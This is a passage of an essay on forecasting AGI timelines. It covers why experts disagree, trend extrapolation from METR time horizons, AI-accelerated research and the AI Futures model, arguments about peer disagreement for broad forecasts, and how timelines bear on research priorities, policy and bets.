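Forecasters may also have corrected their AGI dates already. ESPAI's HLMI date moved from 2059 to 2042 between the 2022 and 2024 rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of LEAP experts who responded in both 2025 and 2026. The share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, on a par with electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025, but then moved up to the same level as the experts. LEAP's AGI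 date of 2050 comes from that same spring survey. The panel could already see how badly its programming forecast had done, so moving the date earlier because of that miss would count it twice.

But the panel had seen earlier surprises too, and it still underestimated what came next. LEAP's experts made their programming forecasts two months after the institute published the tournament's results in September 2025. A group whose forecasts are still too slow after each correction probably hasn't corrected enough, although the panel's METR forecast in the spring was much closer than its earlier ones. The mathematics results of September and October 2026 came after LEAP's last AGI question, so the 2050 date doesn't yet reflect them.

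## Why do people who see the same evidence give different dates?

Question wording and the choice of respondents explain some of the spread in AGI dates. But Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have disagreed in this way for years. When they went through the evidence together in 2023, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 4 years away, and Erdil's was 40.

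They debated again in November 2026. By then Erdil, who had moved to Google DeepMind, had a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they disagreed mainly about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that one would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

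Disagreement about the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 could account for most of the gap between forecasters' medians. Suppose two forecasters agree that, if there is no explosion by then, full automation is equally likely in each of the following 30 years. One gives the explosion a 55% chance, so her median falls before 2029. The other gives it a 20% chance, so he needs another 30 percentage points to reach 50%. With the remaining 80 points spread evenly over 30 years, that takes a little over 11 years, which puts his median in 2040.

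Someone who gives an early and narrow forecast has to believe that a measurable trend leads to AGI, that the trend will continue, and that AI itself will speed it up. Doubting any of these makes later dates more likely without ruling out the early ones, so the forecast becomes wider as well as later.

### Extending a trend to a threshold

In the simplest argument for early dates, forecasters take a measure of AI ability that has grown steadily, choose the level at which they expect some milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach it. They often use METR's time horizon for software tasks, which had reached 3.1 hours at 80% success by May 2026.

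Kokotajlo's group has used this trend to forecast the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, compared with METR's original estimate of 7 months.

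At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 3.1 hours to one year takes about 9.3 doublings, and going to three years takes about 10.9.

| Doubling time | Reaches one year of work | Reaches three years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June 2029 | January 2030 |
| 5.5 months | August 2030 | May 2031 |
| 7 months | October 2031 | September 2032 |

People who accept the trend can disagree a lot about the threshold and still give similar dates. Tripling the threshold adds less than a year in every row, while slowing the doubling time from 4 months to 7 adds more than two years. Raising the threshold a hundredfold would add 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at the fastest rate.

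The larger disagreement is about whether any threshold on this scale would be enough. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study had little to do with the date of AGI and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has sped up since then, which weakens the second claim but not the first. The essay notes that by 2018 language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were useless for most tasks.

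The starting point also depends on which tasks we measure. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the time horizon at 50% success is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's own set. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, it is a third to a half as long as on METR's. The horizon on the easily checked tasks is therefore 40 to 60 times as long as on the internal ones. Growth by that factor takes about two years if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and more than three if it doubles every 7.

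Capability indices, which combine many test scores into one number, have a similar problem. Two curves can fit the past data about equally well but reach a distant threshold years apart. Epoch AI fitted eight curve shapes to each of its capability datasets, and the slowest curve shape assumed a constant rate of progress.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A straight extrapolation assumes that research will continue at its recent pace. If AI does more of the research, each improvement in AI could make the next one come sooner. But improvements also get harder to find, so whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger.

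Suppose AI already does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips, and that doubling the quality of its software doubles the speed of research. If each doubling takes 40% more work than the last, it will take 70% as long (1.4 times the work at twice the speed). If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take 8.4 months, then 5.9 months and so on, and any number of doublings could happen within 40 months. If each doubling instead takes four times as much work as the last, the second will take 24 months and the third 48, so progress will keep slowing.

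The fixed number of chips matters because researchers need chips to run experiments. If AI researchers have to wait for chips, so that better software speeds up research by only 40%, the gain exactly cancels the extra difficulty and every doubling takes 12 months. Small differences in the speedup or the extra difficulty determine whether progress is explosive or steady, and nobody has measured either well.

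In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI development were strengthening but not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. AI could still have made research much faster. A company that now works twice as fast will keep getting faster only if each new improvement adds enough speed to outweigh the growing difficulty of making further improvements.

The best evidence on how much faster research has become came out on 5 November, after METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main result, which is that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and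 guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

This figure is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's caveats, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would exaggerate the acceleration. METR thought the true figure for well-specified tasks could be from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, as saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. His reason is plausible, but without that evidence outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

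The report changed some readers' forecasts much more than others', partly because they had expected different things. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz hardly changed his forecast, because he had already believed what the companies were saying about their internal progress.

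### How the AI Futures model combines the two arguments

The AI Futures Project combines both arguments in one simulation, the AI Futures model. The model tracks "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. The group first uses a trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The model then simulates growth in chips, human researchers and AI labour. As AI does more coding, software improves faster, so effective compute also rises faster. Once coding is automated, further progress depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

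The original version used METR's time horizons to set the requirement for an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other trends: the revenue of the leading AI company and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They give uplift the most weight, because it is clearer how much uplift an automated coder would provide than how long a task it could complete.

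The simplest version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is a little over four doublings and takes about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in May 2028.

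Other starting figures give quite different dates. With a current uplift of 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in a trial, the same method gives May 2029. With the uplift of about 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, it gives early 2027 for the arrival of the automated coder.

Neither figure is reliable. METR (2026) explains that its trial probably missed some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most, so the true speed-up could be much higher. Staff surveys probably overstate the speed-up. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In October, some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's newest model made them about 12 times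 as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

Of the inputs that forecasts take from time horizons, the doubling time matters most. In the table above, shortening it from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date for a three-year threshold forward by 16 months. Lowering the threshold from three years to one, with the doubling time still at 5.5 months, brings the date forward by nine months. After Kokotajlo made both changes and included newer test results, his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

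After that milestone, the three forecasters' dates depend on how quickly they expect research taste to improve as AI becomes more capable. In August Kokotajlo set this parameter at 3, Brendan Halstead at 2.69 and Eli Lifland at 2.3, though all three used the same model and had access to the same evidence. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's, partly because Kokotajlo's seem to need a multi-step argument that Alexander can't entirely follow. That argument is meant to explain why a shortage of computing power won't slow improvements in software.

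METR's November report greatly changed these forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the report implied a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, counting 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, as AI's contribution. They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

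| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

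All the forecasters in the group now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of the first milestone before 2029.

The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because they all rely heavily on data from one company over about a year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the same evidence and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, since small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date.

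### The case for a longer wait

Erdil mainly objects to the feedback loop. He doubts that better AI researchers could keep making rapid progress with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, and he thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. If he is right, software improvements would still bring AGI closer, but further progress would soon require new chips, new data and the results of slow experiments.

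In 2025 he expected AGI to take decades, based on a broader argument that AI's abilities are very uneven. Solving a hard mathematics problem may be much easier for AI than acting sensibly over months, with changing goals and incomplete information. On this view, progress in mathematics is weak evidence of when AI will be able to run a project. Each missing ability might take a long time to develop, and nobody knows how many are missing, so his forecast is late and covers a wide range of dates.

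Redwood Research's comparison of task types somewhat supports this argument. AI companies can train a model on millions of problems when a computer checks the answers, but they can't easily do the same for negotiating with a supplier or deciding what a department should work on next. Redwood also found that the gap between METR's tasks and companies' internal tasks doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. If the gap stays at two or three times, it would delay AI by only one or two doublings. The case that AGI is decades away therefore depends on abilities that software tasks don't measure at all.

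Learning on the job may be one source of the disagreement. A new employee gets better over months by noticing mistakes and picking up how a company works, while current models retain little of what they learn from one job to the next. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has argued for a year and a half that this makes models less productive. He thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 should be able to automate all white-collar work. Yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

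Kokotajlo also accepts that today's AI learns inefficiently, but he expects the problem to disappear fairly quickly once AI has automated AI research. So the two sides can agree on what AI can't do now and still disagree about whether that weakness must be fixed before AI can automate research. Automated researchers may be able to fix it themselves if they can work well without learning on the job, but if good research requires that ability, lacking it will hold them back from the start.

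METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and saw no evidence that any of them would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It wasn't confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. The assessment also doesn't cover bottlenecks that might start to matter later, such as in 2029. Kokotajlo's group replies to the argument about chips that roughly half of AI's progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so making that half ten times faster would make overall progress about five times faster even if the number of chips stayed the same. This assumes that algorithms can keep improving without larger experiments, which may have helped researchers discover earlier improvements.

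The people with short timelines take some of these obstacles seriously. Lifland thought that adding data to the group's model would probably move its dates a little later, and Halstead worried that AI's unreliable judgment might hold back automated coding even as its technical skill increased. Erdil, for his part, expects AI to keep improving. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

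### Why the chance of AGI might fall after 2030

Someone who can't decide between these cases has reason to put a lot of probability on the next few years and spread the rest over many decades. AI companies have been increasing their computing power mostly by spending more, and spending can't outgrow the economy for long.

OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $100 billion a year. If that quadrupled annually, it would equal the world economy in five years. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that revenue at the frontier companies he counted grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. Faster growth pays for more chips, but it also brings revenue to the limit set by the size of the world economy sooner, in three years if revenue grows tenfold annually.

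Suppose AGI needs between one and a million times today's computing power, and each of the six tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to be the one that is enough. If computing power quadruples every year from 2027 to 2030, it covers 2.4 of the six steps, so AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If growth then drops to 40% a year, each further step takes nearly seven years, and the probability rises by only about 2.4 percentage points a year. The median is then 2035 and the 90th percentile is 2051. These inputs are invented, but they show how a slowdown in spending could produce a curve like Forecaster A's, with a large chance of early arrival and a long late tail.

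One objection is that AGI may need an idea nobody has had, rather than more computing power. If so, a bigger data centre may do little to produce that idea, and early dates should get less probability. The yearly chance of AGI might then stay level or even rise after 2030, as more people work on the problem.

People who believe in the feedback loop object that a slowdown in spending might not slow AI much if AI can improve its own software on a fixed number of chips. The chance of AGI could then stay high after 2030. AI might also grow the economy, which would raise the limit on spending.

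The 2030 date for a slowdown is also uncertain. Alexander expects a shortage of computing power around 2028, while a recession or a failed round of fundraising could cause one earlier. Averaging over several possible slowdown dates gives a curve that flattens gradually. The argument supports a higher chance of AGI in the next few years than in the years after, but it is weak evidence for a sharp drop in any particular year.

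### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind AI 2027. That model, since replaced by the AI Futures model, gave a lot of weight to curves in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

On such a curve, the time horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the entire infinite series of doublings takes 40 months. A time horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 would reach one year in June 2028, three years that August, and infinity by September 2029. If the horizon were only one second in May 2026, with the same doubling time, it would still reach one year in mid-2029, about a year later than if it had started at 3.1 hours.

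titotal objected that the model's early dates therefore came mostly from the assumed shape of the curve, with little influence from how capable AI was at the start. The group had given little evidence for that shape, and other curves that fitted the past results led to very different dates.

Lifland accepted some of the criticism and corrected errors in the model, but he and his colleagues defended the idea that the curve bends upwards. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. An AI that could do everything a person can would also have no maximum task length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point. That is a reasonable argument for faster growth eventually, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement about this acceleration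 among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, which was part of why they added the other two methods.

### Does a formal model make its users overconfident?

A forecaster can vary every number in a simulation and still not account for the possibility that its equations are wrong. The resulting range of dates is then too narrow, and anyone who adopts it is overconfident. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers stress-test influential models of AI progress as thoroughly as they do climate models, and titotal's critique includes some of that testing.

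Some of the group adjusted the model's results using their own judgment. Lifland's 2025 model gave December 2028 as its median for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. Halstead similarly lowered the newer model's probabilities. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because all three methods had given him about the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

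In August, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If METR's estimate is right, the model was badly overconfident in a forecast that was too slow. The adjustments Lifland and Halstead made for unknown mistakes moved their dates later, which would have made this error worse. But if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the model may not have been wrong at all.

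A surprise this large should also reduce trust in the model. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the model was broadly right, and thought that if it was wrong there was a 30% chance of a speed-up this large. Seeing the speed-up would lower her confidence to about 35%. This is a reason to be careful with February 2027, the earliest date in the group's November results, because it comes from the few runs of the same model that happened to match METR's figure. The group looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion. Its previous major revision had moved the forecast later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence forecast for 2034.

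So the charge is right about the model's own ranges, but it isn't a reason to prefer later dates in general. It applies equally to forecasters who expect a long wait. Someone who believes that bottlenecks will prevent an intelligence explosion also has a model, though it may not be written down. If that model gives a 1% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, the forecaster should still ask how likely the model is to be wrong. If there is a 20% chance that it is wrong, and a 50% chance of AGI by then if it is, the overall probability is about 11%.

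Erdil makes this kind of allowance by giving a 10% to 20% chance to an explosion he doesn't expect. His record suggests he needs it, since over three years his median estimate of the wait has fallen from 40 years to about 14. By the end of 2024, progress had been somewhat slower than in Kokotajlo's 2023 scenario for that year, but substantially faster than in Erdil's.

Estimating the chance of AGI from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened, seems to avoid such assumptions. Past technologies are the clearest guide to how quickly people adopt something that already works. Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, and he expects AI to take about half as long because it has spread faster so far. We can't infer from this when AI will be able to do the jobs.

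One standard rule estimates when something will happen using only how long people have already tried. If they have tried for 70 years without success, the rule gives about a 5% chance of success in the next four years and a 50% chance in the next 71. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the rule puts the median date for AGI around 2097.

But the rule doesn't specify whether to count years, research or computing power. If researchers do as much work on AI between now and the end of 2030 as they have done so far, counting research gives about a 50% chance of AGI by then. If the total computing power ever used for AI quadruples every year, counting computing power gives more than 99%. A forecaster who quotes only the 5% from counting years assumes that a year of AI research in 2027 counts for no more than a year in 1960.

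## How wide should a forecast be when experts disagree?

Even after years of debate, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most of us shouldn't pick a side when experts disagree like this.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues for a forecast that is neither short nor long but covers a wide range of dates. His main argument runs roughly like this:

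1. Intelligent, well-informed people disagree about when AI will transform the world, and new evidence hasn't ended the disagreement.
2. Nobody is well placed to show that their own judgment is better than everyone else's.
3. A narrow forecast gives the other side almost no chance of being right, although equally good judges who disagree with us should be right about half the time.
4. So each person should spread their probability widely.

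The lack of a track record supports the second step. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers know the subject but aren't trained forecasters, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but lack expertise in AI, and no data exist on how to weight the two groups.

Ord also observes that many experts' own forecasts are wide. Even someone who copied Kokotajlo's forecast would have an 80% interval of more than twenty years. This second argument doesn't need any theory of disagreement, but it works only if the experts are right to be so unsure.

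### What philosophers say about disagreement

Philosophers call two people "peers" on a question if they are equally well informed and equally good at judging it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known example by David Christensen, in which five friends split a restaurant bill. Christensen works out in his head that each owes $43, but a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. He should lower his confidence in his own answer until he considers the two about equally likely to be right, a position called the "equal weight" view.

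Giving both answers equal weight means treating each as equally likely to be right, not believing that each person owes $44. Likewise, if one forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and an equally good one is sure that it will arrive between 2045 and 2055, the equal weight view puts half the probability on each period, not on a narrow range around 2040, which both of them think is wrong. So, as Ord says, the view leads to a broad forecast when peers are confident and far apart.

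The equal weight view also limits the reasons we can give for ignoring a peer. Erdil can't dismiss Kokotajlo's judgment just because Kokotajlo expects an explosion. He would need a reason independent of the dispute, such as a poor record on similar questions. The independent evidence we have is limited and mixed. AI experts forecast test scores better than superforecasters did in 2022, but the superforecasters have since caught up. This evidence might justify giving some people more weight than others, but not giving one person all the weight.

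In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view because it doesn't account for what the evidence supports. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one concludes that a claim is 80% likely while the other says 20%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, even if the evidence supports 20%. Kelly thinks the person who read the evidence correctly may have to move a little, but less than the person who misread it.

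He also gives a case in which averaging makes people too confident. The evidence supports only a 30% chance, but two people misread it as 70% and 90%. They meet, settle on 80%, and each takes the other's opinion as confirmation. Two colleagues at an AI company could make the same mistake about whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and so could two sceptics in a university department. Deferring to peers produces a broad forecast only if we consult people who disagree with us.

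Kelly seems right that the original evidence still matters. But Kokotajlo and Erdil each think they have read it correctly, so Kelly's view doesn't help them work out who should change their forecast. Kelly accepts that an outsider who knows only the two opinions, and can't examine the evidence, may reasonably split the difference. Most ministers and newspaper readers are close to that position, and Ord's argument is strongest for them.

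Some philosophers go further than Kelly and defend "steadfast" views, on which we may keep our own estimate after hearing a peer's. One reason is that we can't avoid relying on our own judgment, even to decide whom to trust. Another is that we may have private evidence. An employee who has tested an unreleased model knows things her critics don't. The usual reply is that the critics have private evidence too. A robotics engineer may have learned from years of failed prototypes why some physical tasks are so hard. The employee needs a reason to think her evidence is better than theirs, beyond the fact that it's hers.

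A third defence is that the same evidence may allow more than one reasonable forecast. This is plausible for AGI, because the evidence is thin and people start from different assumptions. One person could reasonably give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and another 30%, even after a long discussion. Evidence that allows 20% is much less likely to allow 95% as well, so this defence does little to justify the most confident forecasts on either side.

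### A broad forecast need not be a late one

Ord and Kokotajlo both have broad forecasts, but Ord's median is eight years later. We can't use his argument for broad forecasts to decide which median is better, because it counts equally against someone who is 95% sure of AGI by 2030 and someone who is 99% sure that it won't come before 2060.

Deferring to others can also make a forecaster assign more probability to both very early and very late dates. Suppose she is fairly sure that AGI will arrive in the 2030s or early 2040s, while a peer thinks it will either come very soon or take a long time. If she gives both forecasts equal weight, she gets the forecast in the last column.

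| Chance of AGI by the end of | Her forecast | Her peer's forecast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| 2035 | 50% | 44% | 47% |
| 2045 | 95% | 61% | 78% |

Her median forecast is now slightly later, but the probability she gives to AGI by 2028 is more than five times as high as before. She has also raised her probability that AGI arrives after 2045 from 5% to 22%.

Ryan Greenblatt described a similar effect in his reply to *Broad Timelines*. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He wrote that deferring to other experts would make his forecast a bit wider and its median later, but would also raise his probability of very short timelines. Overall, he didn't think deferring made much difference.

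Whether that is reasonable depends on whom he counts as a peer. If the other experts averaged 10% for the same two and a half years, giving their average as much weight as his own view would lower his 25% to 17.5%. Giving his own view four times as much weight would lower it only to 22%. So either he trusts his own reading of the arguments much more than theirs, or the people he would defer to mostly agree with him.

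He also said that his views already draw on conversations with many people. Averaging his views with those people's forecasts would count some opinions twice. To avoid what he calls "deference cascades", he usually states a figure close to what he would believe without deferring. Otherwise, people could defer to his forecast without realising that he had formed it by deferring to theirs.

Counting expert opinions is hard because, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2018) notes, people don't always form their opinions independently. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten forecasters give AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and two give it 10%, for an average of 43%. If the ten all rely on the same argument about the same test results, and we count them as one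 opinion, the average falls to 23%. The right figure is probably somewhere between, because ten people who have checked an argument are better evidence than one. The same correction could apply to a thousand survey respondents who all learned the same reasons for doubt as students.

### Working on early dates without expecting them

A sensible choice of work depends on both how likely each AGI timeline is and how much good a researcher can do if it turns out to be right. She may therefore spend all her time preparing for AGI by 2030 without thinking it will probably arrive by then, although people often infer that forecast from her work.

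Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance. If she spent a year on emergency safeguards, she would cut the risk of disaster by 4 percentage points if AGI comes by then, because few other people would have had time to help, and by nothing if it comes later. If she spent the year training new researchers, she would cut the risk by 1 point if AGI comes later, and by nothing if it comes by 2030.

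The safeguards reduce the risk by 1 point on average (a 25% chance of a 4-point reduction), and the training by 0.75 points (a 75% chance of a 1-point reduction). She should work on the safeguards, even though she thinks AGI is three times as likely to arrive after 2030 as before. The training becomes the better choice only if she puts the chance of AGI before 2030 below 20%.

Greenblatt thinks most people in the field should focus on short timelines because fewer people are working on them, it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's, and he expects the danger to be greater if AGI comes soon. He also thinks work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at later dates is less likely to help if AGI comes early.

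Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, questions part of this. It argues that more time would let people who want to make AI safe raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. It also estimates that, provided humans keep control of AI, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, largely because a very early arrival is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

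That comparison leaves out how likely each case is. If she gives the 2027 case a 20% chance and the 2035 case a 40% chance, she would need to cut the risk by 3 points in the earlier case to do as much good on average. Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet the 1.5-point condition, while donors probably do more good by preparing for the middle dates, because large sums take time to spend well. The value estimates are guesses about the distant future, so the exact threshold isn't very reliable. The method still shows that two people with the same forecast can reasonably make different plans.

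### Unequal costs for governments

A common argument is that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues write that if powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous systems could come into use without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050 instead, they write, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff and testing facilities that it could use anyway.

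But money spent on preparing for AGI can't go to present problems, and badly designed rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors and discourage useful research. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear, and because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

To see when a disagreement about dates matters, suppose a government can avoid £40 billion of harm if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. The table gives the lowest chance of arrival by then at which each programme is worth its cost.

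| Programme | Cost | Value if AGI comes later | Lowest chance of AGI by 2030 that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | £2 billion | None | 5% |
| Large | £10 billion | None | 25% |
| Large, with other uses | £10 billion | £5 billion | 14% |

Forecaster A gave AGI a 34% chance by the end of 2030 and Forecaster B gave it 15%. Both should support the small programme, so the government doesn't need to decide which forecaster is right. They disagree about the large programme, but if half the money would go to things that are useful anyway, B should narrowly support it too.

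The weak point in this calculation is the £40 billion. If it were £40 trillion, the small programme would be worth paying for at a 0.005% chance of early AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution, so they favour measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives. For other measures, the date they assume depends on the type of policy. Security policy should assume the earlier plausible dates, because a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast. Help for workers can mostly wait until jobs are visibly affected, but governments need years to build the systems to deliver it.

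Ord thinks different groups make opposite mistakes. Governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival. A minister who hears that experts are unsure may plan around the date he prefers. Ord compares him to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. AI safety specialists may have gone beyond insuring against early arrival and started betting on it. He isn't sure of this, because it's hard to know everything they are working on.

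Ord's example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A project that is several times better than the alternatives would still be much better than them after losing 20%. For someone who puts the chance at 50%, the book would lose half its value, but even that would not always be decisive. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2026 interview with Ord, Ord accepts that work on short timelines has special advantages, including being more neglected, and wants a balanced mix of projects.

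### What bets can reveal

People who really believe in short timelines should be willing to bet on them. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), Vasco Grilo, who expects a much longer wait, publicly offered an even bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation, on whether a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI would resolve by the end of 2028. He would pay if it did and collect in January 2029 if it didn't. He suspected that people were declining because they didn't really believe in short timelines.

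But someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 may also expect it to kill her, or to cause so much upheaval that she never gets paid. Suppose she thinks she has a 50% chance of winning, but only an 80% chance of being paid if she wins. On average she loses 10% of her stake. Grilo suggested moving the deadline to a date by which she thinks superintelligence is 60% likely. She would then gain 8% on average, because she would have a 48% chance of being paid (80% of 60%) and a 40% chance of losing.

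This solves the problem of not being paid, but money may still be worth less to her after superintelligence. She might expect AI to make everyone rich, or think that money can affect how AI turns out only if she spends it beforehand. If a dollar after superintelligence is worth half as much to her as a dollar without it, she still loses 16% on average with the later deadline.

The bettor who expects upheaval can avoid this by taking the money first. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes such a bet from 2024. Grilo paid Colbourn €10,000 at the start, and Colbourn owes him €20,000 if AI hasn't killed everyone by the end of 2027. Grilo assumed he could otherwise have earned 5% a year, which would have turned his money into about €12,000. To break even, he needed a 60% chance of getting the €20,000.

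By the same calculation, Colbourn breaks even if he gives AI a 40% chance of killing everyone by then. Taking the bet doesn't imply that he puts the chance above 40%, though, because he planned to give the money to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and thought that $10,000 in 2024 would do more good there than $19,000 at the end of 2027. On that view, a chance of catastrophe just above 5% would make the bet worthwhile. Grilo's acceptance suggests little more than that he puts the chance below 40%, since he would have accepted the same terms whether he was 65% or 99.9% sure of being repaid.

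Refusing such a bet isn't good evidence of insincerity either. For the person who gets the money first, the bet works like a loan at about 21% a year, repaid only if the world survives. Someone who shares Colbourn's fears but can borrow from a bank at 8% would be better off doing that.

Another solution is to bet on milestones that should come well before any upheaval. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu challenged a claim that there was a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They bet at even odds, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that at most one event on a list would happen by January 2026. The list included an AI scoring above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam, and a company using hardware worth $1 billion to train one model.

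Two people accepted the bet that Barnett and Besiroglu offered. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both more than two years before the deadline. The result is evidence that they had underestimated AI progress, and the winners could spend the money. But it doesn't settle the original dispute, because AI could pass all the bet's milestones and still be decades from AGI.

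Market prices combine many people's bets, weighted by how much money each person puts in. High share prices for AI companies suggest that investors expect large profits, but useful tools could produce those profits without AGI. Sarma and colleagues consider investment a fairly robust sign of what the industry believes about near-term progress, but warn that investors can create bubbles or invest too little.

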